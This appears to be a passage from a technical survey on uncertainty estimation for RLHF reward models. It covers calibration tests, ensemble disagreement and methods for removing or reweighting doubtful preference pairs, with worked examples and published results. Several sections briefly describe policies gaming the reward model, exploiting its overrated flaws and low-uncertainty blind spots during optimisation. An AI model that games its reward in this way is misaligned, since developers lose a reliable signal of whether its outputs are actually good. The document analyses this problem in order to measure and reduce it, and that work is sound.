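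Another limitation of the ECE is that a model can get a perfect score by always predicting the average success rate, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out. With preference pairs in random order, a reward model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of 0. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, can distinguish this model from a more informative one. Lower is better, and the constant prediction scores 0.25, compared with about 0.20 for the invented reward model above.

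More accurate reward models are usually better calibrated. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 baseline with 32 billion parameters had an accuracy of 69.6% on RewardBench and an ECE of 0.27, while the best of the paper's own models at that size reached 90.9% and 0.05. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency on RewardBench 2, a harder successor in which the reward model picks the best of four responses. The correlation was strong but not perfect, and was weakest for mathematics and for precise instruction following, where a response must meet constraints that a program can check. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip makes such a response wholly wrong, so the reward model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. Developers working on instruction following therefore have particular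 reason to measure calibration separately from accuracy.

### Confidence bounds and confident errors

None of these tests involves u. An ordinary reward model with no uncertainty estimate can pass them all.

*RewardUQ* tests u by checking the bounds that u implies for each preference probability. A lower bound fails if it is higher than the observed frequency, and an upper bound fails if it is lower. The expected bound calibration error averages the size of these failures over bins, and bounds that hold add nothing to it. For the 20 pairs in the top bin, for example, the average prediction was 95%, but annotators agreed on 85%. If the lower bounds average 80%, they hold, even though the predictions were overconfident. If they average 90%, they are 5 points too high. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, so these 20 cases are a tenth of the 200 total and add 0.5 points to the error.

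Bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would never fail, but they would be useless. Bound calibration therefore needs a companion test that rewards narrow intervals. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses, each the mean plus or minus a multiple of u, do not overlap. It then splits the predictions by whether they are confident and whether they are right. The same 100 pairs might divide like this:

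| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Not confident | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The estimator's 40 confident predictions are right 85% of the time, and the others 60%. Six of the confident predictions are wrong, compared with about 12 if the estimator had picked 40 pairs at random. These 6 errors deserve the most attention because a filter or penalty based on u will leave them in place.

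Chance is too easy a comparison, because predictions with larger margins tend to be right more often anyway. If u were the same for every response, a prediction would count as confident whenever its margin exceeded a fixed threshold. In the invented set, the 40 pairs with the largest margins include all 30 pairs above 80% and half of those between 70% and 80%, so about 32 would be right and 8 wrong. The estimator therefore leaves only 2 fewer errors than an ordinary reward model would with the same number of confident predictions. A developer can run this control by replacing every u with the average u and adjusting the multiple until 40 pairs are confident again.

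The multiple also affects comparisons between estimators. Doubling it widens every interval, so some correct and incorrect predictions no longer count as confident. Two estimators are easier to compare when each marks the same share of pairs as confident.

### How well ensemble disagreement tracked error

A reward model can be well calibrated while its uncertainty estimate is nearly uninformative. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found this in an early test of ensembles. They fine-tuned small language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. Each ensemble member had its own randomly initialised output layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

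To test whether disagreement between ensemble members tracks error, Gleave and Irving needed to know the error on each pair. A single human label can't provide it, because an annotator may make an unusual choice on a pair that the reward model has judged correctly. They therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs. For each test pair, they could then compare the variance across members with the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability.

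The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in error. Giving each member different training data made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving's explanation was that all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model and stayed close to it. A year later, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs, which fits this explanation. Gleave and Irving thought ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, or that developers would have to build uncertainty into pretraining.

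Gleave and Irving also used these weak disagreement estimates to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, but the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. They tested only summarisation, though, and chose only from existing pairs. Random selection may be harder to beat on such a narrow task than in open-ended conversation.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four estimators

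*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, applied the same tests to an ensemble of small heads, a LoRA ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout on a DPO policy and a Bayesian linear head. The ETH Zurich group built these methods on two families of starting models. Qwen 3 is a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

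For each method, the group searched for good settings on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. They first ruled out settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound calibration error above 0.01. They then trained each model on UltraFeedback, on Skywork's preference dataset of 77,000 pairs and on the 273,000 pairs used for the Tulu 3 model. For the final tests, they used RewardBench and averaged the scores over its four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

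To rank the results, *RewardUQ* combines the four-way split into one score. With R and W for the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CR and CW for the confident ones among them,

ranking score = CR / (R + 0.2W) − CW / (W + 0.2R).

The invented set scores 34/76 − 6/44 = 0.31. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of estimator.

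Like the small heads, the Bayesian linear head did much better with Skywork-Reward-V2 as its backbone. With an ordinary Qwen 3 backbone, both did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt more of the model to the task. The group concludes that much of the earlier work would have benefited from starting with a reward model. This is useful advice, but the comparison does not separate the effect of starting with a reward model from the effect of more data, because Skywork-Reward-V2 had already learned from roughly 100 to 400 times as many preference pairs as the datasets in this study contain.

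Accurate reward models also get higher ranking scores even when their uncertainty estimates are worthless. If every interval in the invented set had zero width, all 100 predictions would count as confident and the score would still be 70/76 − 30/44 = 0.24. A reward model with 90% accuracy and no uncertainty estimate would score 0.62, twice as much as the invented model with its estimate. The Skywork models were more accurate as well as more often confident and right, so their lead in the ranking is only partly evidence about u.

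Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. The share of confident errors fell with size, but more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. If total errors fall faster than confident errors, an uncertainty filter will miss a larger proportion of the errors that remain. For example, going from 30 errors with 6 of them confident to 20 errors with 5 confident is an improvement, but the proportion the filter would miss rises from 20% to 25%. Small models were less overconfident. Their probabilities clustered near 50%, and they were slightly overconfident on the pairs where they were more certain.

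Calibration on RewardBench was reasonable, with an ECE typically below 0.10 and a bound calibration error typically below 0.04. The exception was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, whose bound calibration error rose sharply. The group suspects overfitting. During its search on UltraFeedback, the group had imposed stricter limits of 0.05 on ECE and 0.01 on bound calibration error, so calibration apparently got worse on a different set of responses, even before any policy was trained.

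*RewardUQ* gives its results as plots rather than exact scores. But its code is public, and each model returns a reward with lower and upper bounds, so developers can repeat the tests on their own data.

The group trained no policies in this study because it wanted to judge the estimates without the variation that PPO or DPO adds. The results therefore don't show which estimator leads to the best policy, or whether any of them would still be informative after a few hundred updates.

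### Why a good result may not carry over to a trained policy

Held-out pairs usually come from the same language models as the training pairs. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses has a flaw that makes the reward model overrate it by 0.5, and all other responses are equally good and correctly scored. A test set of 500 pairs will contain about one flawed response, which is too few to affect accuracy or calibration. With β = 0.1, the factor of 148 from the exact solution raises the share of flawed responses from 0.1% to 13%. If u is low on them, the estimate fails on the responses that the policy has learned to produce more often, and the held-out test will not have detected the failure.

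*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is not a statistically consistent estimate for the updated policy. Retraining the reward model during the run, with more weight on responses the current policy favours, improved results on summarisation and chat. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses from the latest policy.

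Gleave and Irving quote early measurements of the shift from OpenAI's work on summarisation. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with annotators on about 70% of pairs from supervised policies, but on only 62% of pairs from a policy trained with human feedback. For a smaller reward model, agreement fell from about 67% to 57%. The shift may not explain the whole drop, because the better policy's summaries may be closer in quality and therefore harder for people to tell apart too.

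The policy's distribution shift can make an ensemble more informative. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models that perform alike on their training distribution can give sharply different scores once the policy has moved away from it. This disagreement is a sign that the scores may be unreliable, but it won't appear if all the members make the same mistake.

Recent experiments disagree about how well held-out accuracy predicts success in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models to act as judges and used their verdicts as the reward. Judges that reasoned before answering did better on static tests. But a separate gold model rated the policies trained with them less favourably, and these policies lost an average of 130 Elo points between their best checkpoint and their last. Policies trained with judges that gave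 only a verdict lost 60. (Elo is a rating derived from wins and losses, as in chess.)

The paper offers the shift in the policy's responses as a hypothesis rather than a measured cause, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training and the gold model's preferences may vary with the responses it is given. The result conflicts with the earlier study of reasoning judges, in which reasoning judges resisted overoptimisation better. Held-out accuracy alone is not enough to show that either kind of judge is safe to use.

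*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides the most direct measurement by tracking a reward's calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training. The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and an answer key showed which of the 25,600 answers in each run were correct. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy never learned to inflate it. An alternative that read probabilities directly from the judge undervalued correct answers about twice as much.

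This is good evidence that calibration can hold under some policy shift. But the run was short, the policy was small, and every question had an answer that a program could check. Open-ended tasks give a policy many more ways to get a high score from a reward model without being right.

### Building a test set from later checkpoints

For open-ended tasks, developers have to collect the evidence from their own policy. They first do a trial run of policy optimisation, saving checkpoints at increasing KL divergence from the reference policy. They then use each checkpoint to answer the same few hundred prompts, none of which were used to train the reward model or the policy.

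Annotators can compare two responses from the same checkpoint to test whether the reward model can still rank the policy's current outputs, as GRPO requires. They can also compare a checkpoint's response with one from the reference policy to test whether the reward model overrates the policy's progress. If the reward model's predicted preference for the newer response averages 85% but annotators choose that response 65% of the time, the model overstates the newer policy's win rate by 20 percentage points. Pairs from the same checkpoint can miss this error if the reward model overrates all of the new responses equally.

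Annotators should see the responses in random order, without knowing which policy wrote them. Giving some pairs to several annotators at every checkpoint also helps. If their agreement with each other falls as much as their agreement with the reward model, the pairs have become harder, but if they still agree with each other, the reward model has become worse. A strong language model can label more pairs more cheaply, but it should not share training data with the reward model, and a sample of its labels should be checked against human labels.

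With 400 pairs and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.2. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 10 points but not one of 3. A random sample also contains few of the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. The developer can collect an extra sample of these responses and report it separately, since its error rates do not represent the policy as a whole.

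To test u, the developer checks whether it rises where errors do. At each checkpoint, they compute the accuracy, the ECE, the bound calibration error and the share of confident errors, keeping the multiple of u fixed. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 60% between the first checkpoint and the last. If confident errors stay at 6%, the estimator has flagged nearly all of the additional mistakes. If they rise to 16%, it has flagged almost none of them, and a penalty based on u would have done little to constrain the policy.

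Best-of-n sampling from the starting policy can replace the trial run and takes less compute. Like policy optimisation, it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats for n = 64. Annotators can compare the selected responses with ordinary ones before policy optimisation begins. However, a long optimisation run can move the policy much further and produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

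Even a good test set goes out of date as the policy changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and responses with unusually high reward but weak independent support. These signals can indicate when to collect new labels. The developer should also repeat the test with checkpoints from a run that uses the uncertainty estimate. Once the objective penalises u, the policy can raise its objective by producing responses for which u is too low, and checkpoints from an unpenalised run may produce few of these.

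## Removing, relabelling and down-weighting doubtful preference pairs

Most developers start with preference pairs that someone has already collected, and annotators often disagree about them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes figures showing that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, and that OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on about 73%. A developer can use the reward model's uncertainty to find doubtful pairs, then drop them, flip or soften their labels, or give them less weight. But a wrong label, a real disagreement and a hard but correct comparison can all produce the same scores.

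### Scoring and sorting the pairs

The developer first scores both responses in every pair with each member of an ensemble, and records the mean and standard deviation of the margin between the two scores. The ensemble members can share a base model to save memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten output heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the ensemble takes up 9.3 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models.

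Reward models in an ensemble should not score pairs they were trained on. A model trained on a wrong label partly fits it, which raises the margin and hides the mistake. The developer can avoid this by splitting the data in half and using a model trained on each half to score the other. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, repeated this with three random splits, so each pair was scored by three models that had not trained on it.

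Sorting by mean margin and by disagreement then gives four groups:

| Mean margin | Individual margins | Likely explanation | Treatment to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below zero | Nearly all negative | A wrong label, or a bias that all members share | Check a sample, then flip if the checkers agree with the ensemble |
| Near zero | All near zero | Two similar responses, or a question that divides people | Soften the label or lower the weight |
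| Near zero | Large, with opposite signs | Too little training data on the subject | Keep, and consider buying more labels |
| Well above zero | Nearly all positive | A clear preference | Keep |

Before changing anything, the developer should have at least two people judge about 100 pairs from each group without seeing the original label or the scores. They need the option of calling a pair a tie, because forced choices would make some ties look like labelling errors. If 84% of a group's labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 16% wrong, but if 55% are wrong, flipping leaves 45% wrong and dropping the group is safer.

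### Four treatments and their losses

Suppose a prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of inflation. The annotator chose a two-sentence answer over a five-paragraph one, but the ensemble scores the long answer higher, with a mean margin of −2. Suppose the margin m from the reward model being trained is also −2. The last column below gives the slope of the loss with respect to m, which determines how strongly training on the pair raises or lowers the margin.

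| Treatment | Loss | Loss at m = −2 | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | −log sigmoid(m) | 2.13 | 0.88 up |
| Drop | 0 | 0 | None |
| Flip the label | −log sigmoid(−m) | 0.13 | 0.12 down |
| Soften the label, ε = 0.2 | −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(m) − ε log sigmoid(−m) | 1.73 | 0.68 up |
| Lower the weight, v = 0.25 | −v log sigmoid(m) | 0.53 | 0.22 up |

Softening, also called label smoothing, treats the recorded choice as correct with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% preference, at a margin of 1.39, and training stops widening the margin there. At ε = 0.5 the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, and ε = 1 is the same as flipping the label. Lowering a pair's weight only slows training on that pair. The loss still falls as the margin grows, so enough passes over the data can still fit a wrong label. Softening has a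 different weakness. When the model ranks a pair against its label, the gradient is almost as large as it would be without softening. The same formulas work for DPO, with the policy's implicit margin as m.

If the annotator chose the short answer because it followed the instruction, the label is correct, and the pair can help correct the reward model's bias toward length. Flipping the label would teach the next model to ignore the two-sentence limit. Flipping is right if the annotator wanted the long answer and pressed the wrong button, but the scores are identical in both cases.

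### Ten reward models vote on Anthropic's data

Wang and colleagues tried an early version of this procedure on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with the data in a different order, and used the term "preference strength" for a pair's mean margin across the models. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

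To check the votes, they sorted their validation pairs by preference strength, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in a group near zero and 95.6% in the highest. If GPT-4's labels are correct, flipping the labels in the lowest group would raise the share of correct labels there to 83.6%, while flipping those in the group near zero would lower it to 45.6%.

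Next they trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data:

- Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Flipping the labels in these groups made the resulting models useful.
- Models trained on the next two tenths were right about half the time.
- Models trained on the remaining tenths did much better, though the highest tenth was not the best. Training loss on it fell quickly to zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Softening the labels helped considerably here.

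Softening had almost no effect on a separately tested group of ambiguous pairs. This is plausible, since a model that already predicts about 50% has little overconfidence to correct.

The standard deviation of the margin across the ten models was stable for pairs with middling mean margins and rose at both extremes. For a question about how to study for a test, the mean margin was −5.86 and the standard deviation 0.75. For two nearly identical replies to a request for a running routine, the mean margin was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.22. Removing the pairs with the highest standard deviation would therefore have discarded some of the clearest labels along with some of the worst, and kept the ambiguous ones.

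For full training runs, Wang and colleagues combined flipping or softening with an adaptive margin, which requires a bigger score difference when the preference is stronger. Their printed formula subtracts this margin outside the sigmoid's logarithm, where it would not affect training, so the intended term is presumably −log sigmoid(m − mean margin). The corrected reward models were more stable and did better overall on validation labels from GPT-4, but the uncorrected models scored higher on the original human labels. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to noise, but it could also mean that the correction moved the reward model away from the annotators' preferences and towards those that language models share.

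They then ran PPO without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence grew rapidly and erratically late in training with the uncorrected reward model, but steadily with the corrected ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting policies on 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpful ones. The corrected reward models clearly improved results on the harmful prompts and helped less on the helpful prompts, which are closer to ordinary instruction following.

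### Uncertainty penalties inside the DPO loss

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, tried to reduce the large weight that DPO can give to mislabelled pairs, using uncertainty from a separate ensemble. With u⁺ and u⁻ for the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected responses, and r⁺ and r⁻ for the policy's implicit rewards, they tested three penalties:

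- additive: −log sigmoid(r⁺ − r⁻ + u⁺ − u⁻)
- absolute: −log sigmoid(r⁺ − r⁻ + u⁺ + u⁻)
- multiplicative: −log sigmoid(exp(u⁺/T) × r⁺ − exp(u⁻/T) × r⁻), where T sets the strength.

The additive version comes from subtracting the uncertainty from the reward in the RLHF objective. It makes DPO raise the probability of an uncertain chosen response less and lower the probability of an uncertain rejected response more. If both responses are equally uncertain, the uncertainty terms cancel and the pair keeps its full influence. The absolute version weakens the update whenever either response is uncertain.

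Houliston and colleagues designed their preferred penalty, the multiplicative one, to weaken updates on uncertain pairs, but at first it strengthens them. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero, and ordinary DPO pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.5. If both exponential factors are 1.3, the strength is 0.65, and it falls below ordinary DPO's only once the implicit margin passes about 1.1. Because the two uncertainties in this example are equal, the penalty is the same as raising β by 30%, which reduces the eventual change in the policy but strengthens the early updates.

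The policy was GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters that was already five years old. Five GPT-2 reward models, each trained on a different 90% of HH-RLHF, provided the uncertainty and averaged 67% accuracy. Houliston and colleagues generated answers to 500 test prompts and scored them with the same ensemble. They also reported scores for the 50 prompts whose recorded responses had the highest uncertainty. These are the mean rewards, with penalties set to 30% strength:

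| Policy | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive penalty | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Absolute penalty | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The standard errors are about 0.01. The multiplicative penalty did best, but its advantage may come partly from larger updates on every pair. Applying the same factor of 1.3 to all pairs would test this. The absolute penalty, which comes closest to down-weighting doubtful pairs, gained little overall and did worse than ordinary DPO on the uncertain prompts.

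The ensemble's scores were also unreliable. For a prompt asking which herbs cure cancer, one penalised policy recommended remedies that included "Lampshade" and "Claudia". The ensemble gave this answer 3.1, compared with 0.6 for the dataset's chosen response, which warned against treating cancer with herbs. Its uncertainty was nearly the same for both answers. No human or independent judge evaluated the outputs, so there is no way to tell from this experiment whether any of the penalties produced better answers.

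Newer methods combine several of these treatments. *TUR-DPO* (2026) weights each pair's DPO loss and adds a reward difference that includes an uncertainty penalty. UDPO, an earlier method from Samsung researchers, also uses uncertainty to weight pairs.

### Annotators who really disagree

Treating every dissenting label as an error assumes that each pair has one correct answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this assumption on two datasets using every annotator's judgement. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so a developer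 who downloaded it would have seen fewer diverging pairs.

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, then labelled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
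| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or hallucinations in a response | 14% | 24% |

Over 75% of disagreements involved complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. The samples are small, but they suggest that most disagreement is not due to carelessness. When annotators disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, removing the pair may remove a chance to teach the policy to ask what the user meant.

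A filter based on small reward margins would not reliably find diverging pairs, those on which annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random diverging pair as more doubtful than a random pair on which annotators agreed, with 0.5 being chance. The margin from a Bradley-Terry reward model scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA scored 0.40 on MultiPref.

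Ties may be part of the reason. On MultiPref, the reward model's predicted preference averaged 79% when annotators agreed on a winner, but 66% when most called the pair a tie. Small margins therefore partly reflect similarity between the two responses, which annotators can agree on.

Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's softens the labels. If three of four annotators prefer one response, the average loss is the same as with ε = 0.25. This made the predictions less extreme, lowering the 79% to 67%, but the margin was no better at identifying disagreement, and its AUROC on MultiPref fell slightly, to 0.44. Reward models that predict a mean and variance, or a distribution over ratings, did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but that is still a weak basis for deleting pairs automatically. A developer who can afford it should keep individual votes instead of reconstructing disagreement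 from a single label.

Many methods for noisy preferences assume that there is one true preference behind the labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) treats recorded choices as an unbiased human preference distorted by cognitive errors and social biases. Experiments also often create the noise artificially. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flips labels in three datasets that it describes as nearly clean. A flipped label on a clear comparison is probably the easiest kind of noise to detect, so success in such a test is weak evidence that a method can handle pairs on which careful people disagree.

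Another option is to keep all the pairs and make the loss less sensitive to errors. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its robust loss outperformed ordinary DPO as the noise increased. This approach avoids deciding which pairs are wrong, but it still cannot distinguish annotators' mistakes from differences in taste.

### The case for removing hard pairs, and the case for keeping them

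A preference pair can be hard to learn from even when its label is correct. Gao, Li and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty as its DPO loss under models that had not trained on it. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty depends mostly on the pair rather than on the training run. Their method, Selective DPO, removes the hardest pairs and trains on the rest from easy to hard. They found that most of the benefit came from removing the hardest pairs rather than from ordering the rest.

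They tested it on UltraFeedback, keeping the easiest half. AlpacaEval 2 compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, using a language model as the judge. The table gives the win rate after a statistical correction for length, followed by the raw win rate:

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% / 12.5% | 18.2% / 15.5% |
| DPO with suspected errors flipped | 15.4% / 13.1% | 19.1% / 15.9% |
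| DPO with all labels softened | 15.2% / 12.7% | 17.7% / 14.8% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% / 28.9% | 24.9% / 25.3% |

Selective DPO also raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama. MT-Bench scores, which range from 1 to 10, rose by only 0.1 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama.

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not mainly label errors. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still fell once training reached those pairs. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but a quarter of them could have been, since flipping them all would then have corrupted the three quarters that were correct. They also ran this test on a small dataset known for its quality, where wrong labels should be rare. The softening comparison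 did not target doubtful labels either, since it assumed that every label was correct with probability 0.6.

Their evidence on model capacity is more direct. For Qwen 2.5 models trained on that small dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. A developer who reuses a small model's filter for a larger one will probably discard pairs that the larger model could learn from.

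Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that hard pairs are harmful under DPO but argue for keeping them. They defined difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings in the dataset, with smaller gaps counting as harder. When they trained Llama 3 separately on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, performance fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. The amount of data cannot explain the drop, since the sets were the same size.

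They attribute the harm to likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. This is a particular risk when the responses share most of their wording. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO on easy pairs and then ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of hard ones:

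- rating gap of at least 0.5: the DPO loss
- rating gap below 0.5: −(1/L) × log π(y⁺ | x), where L is the number of tokens in y⁺.

The threshold sent 7,387 of UltraFeedback's pairs, about 12%, to supervised fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO beat DPO and many of its variants on three benchmarks judged by language models. A wrong label also does less damage in supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate a response rated almost as highly as the alternative. But the supervised loss never uses the rejected response, so MixDPO's gains are evidence that the chosen responses are worth imitating, not that the hard comparisons were informative.

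The scores in the two papers are not comparable. Both trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, but Pang and colleagues measured a length-corrected win rate of 9.4% for ordinary DPO, about half the 18.2% in the table above. Both papers also studied DPO rather than RLHF with a separate reward model. Likelihood displacement cannot occur in a reward model, because it assigns no probabilities to responses, and Gao, Li and colleagues say their principle may not carry over to RLHF with a separate reward model. In the HH-RLHF experiment, a reward model learned almost nothing from ambiguous pairs alone, but they may still be useful alongside clearer ones.

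Researchers nevertheless often remove small-margin pairs as a routine cleaning step. *Soft Specialists* (2026) kept only UltraFeedback pairs with a score gap above 1 to ensure a high-quality signal. Pang and colleagues found that about half of the dataset's pairs have a gap below 1, so a rule like this can discard tens of thousands of comparisons without anyone checking whether the labels were wrong.

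### Baselines that a filter has to beat

A filtered dataset can do better than the full one just because training takes fewer steps. A filter based on uncertainty should therefore also beat three simpler filters that remove the same number of pairs.

The first control is to remove pairs at random, with the same number of training steps and the same learning-rate schedule. The main Selective DPO comparison lacked this control, as did the DPO experiment by Lou and colleagues. The Selective DPO training curves provide a partial control, because a run in random order has seen a random half of the data by its midpoint. Runs on easier pairs generally did better, but the random run has not finished its learning-rate schedule at that point.

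*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) compares its own filter with random and margin-based filters. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on UltraFeedback, both clean and with 20% or 40% of the pairs mismatched. The random and margin-based filters remove 5% or 10% of the pairs, while the paper's own filter has no fixed rate. This difference matters when noise is high, because with 40% of pairs mismatched, even a perfect filter that removed 10% of all pairs would leave a third of the rest mismatched. A fair random baseline would remove as many pairs as the proposed filter did.

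The second baseline uses one reward model and removes the pairs with the lowest margins. If this does as well as an ensemble, the extra reward models add nothing. A more precise test takes pairs with similar mean margins and checks whether human reviewers find more wrong labels where ensemble disagreement is higher.

The third baseline filters by length, for example by first removing the pairs whose chosen response is shortest relative to the rejected one. Reward models and language-model judges often score long answers higher, so an uncertainty filter may select for length without the developer noticing. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends towards longer responses. With Mistral, the method's raw win rate rose by 16.4 points and its length-corrected win rate by 12.0, so length probably explains some of the gain but not most of it. To test instruction following more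 directly, the developer can include prompts with limits that a program can check, such as "answer in two sentences", and count how often each policy meets them.

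## Ordering and weighting training data by uncertainty: the 2024 Samsung experiments

A developer can also keep every preference pair and use uncertainty to set the order of the pairs in training or the weight each one gets. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024) at Samsung SDS tried both in *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained one reward model with an uncertainty estimate and used it to order pairs for DPO, to weight pairs in the DPO loss, and to weight ordinary instruction data, which contains no comparisons. In the abstract, they claim gains over existing methods "by a large margin". Most of the reported scores rose, but the experiments don't rule out explanations other than the uncertainty estimate.

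### The reward model and its training data

Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for one epoch on 432,750 comparisons from five public datasets. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The last column below gives the average aleatoric uncertainty in nats, which can't exceed 0.69.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
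| BeaverTails-Helpful | 145,978 | 74.0% | 0.617 |
| Anthropic-Helpful | 118,261 | 67.8% | 0.573 |
| OpenAI-Summarize | 92,858 | 69.0% | 0.478 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 42,510 | 50.1% | 0.037 |
| Synthetic-GPT-J | 33,143 | Not reported | 0.005 |

On Anthropic-Harmless, the reward model's accuracy was no better than chance, yet its average uncertainty was about as low as if it had predicted every pair with 99% confidence. GPT-4 had written the chosen responses in this dataset, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. That would explain the low accuracy only if the held-out pairs kept their original responses, and the paper doesn't say whether they did.

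The reward model also scored pairs from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Lee and colleagues generated a ChatGPT answer to each instruction and had GPT-4 choose between it and the human one. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer 9,914 times and the human answer 1,997 times. The reward model's accuracy on Dolly was 84.6%, only slightly better than the 83% or so that always choosing ChatGPT's answer would score.

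Dolly was the only preference dataset in the later experiments that the reward model had not trained on. For the others, it estimated uncertainty on its own training pairs, and Lee and colleagues note that this made epistemic uncertainty generally low.

### Balanced Entropy

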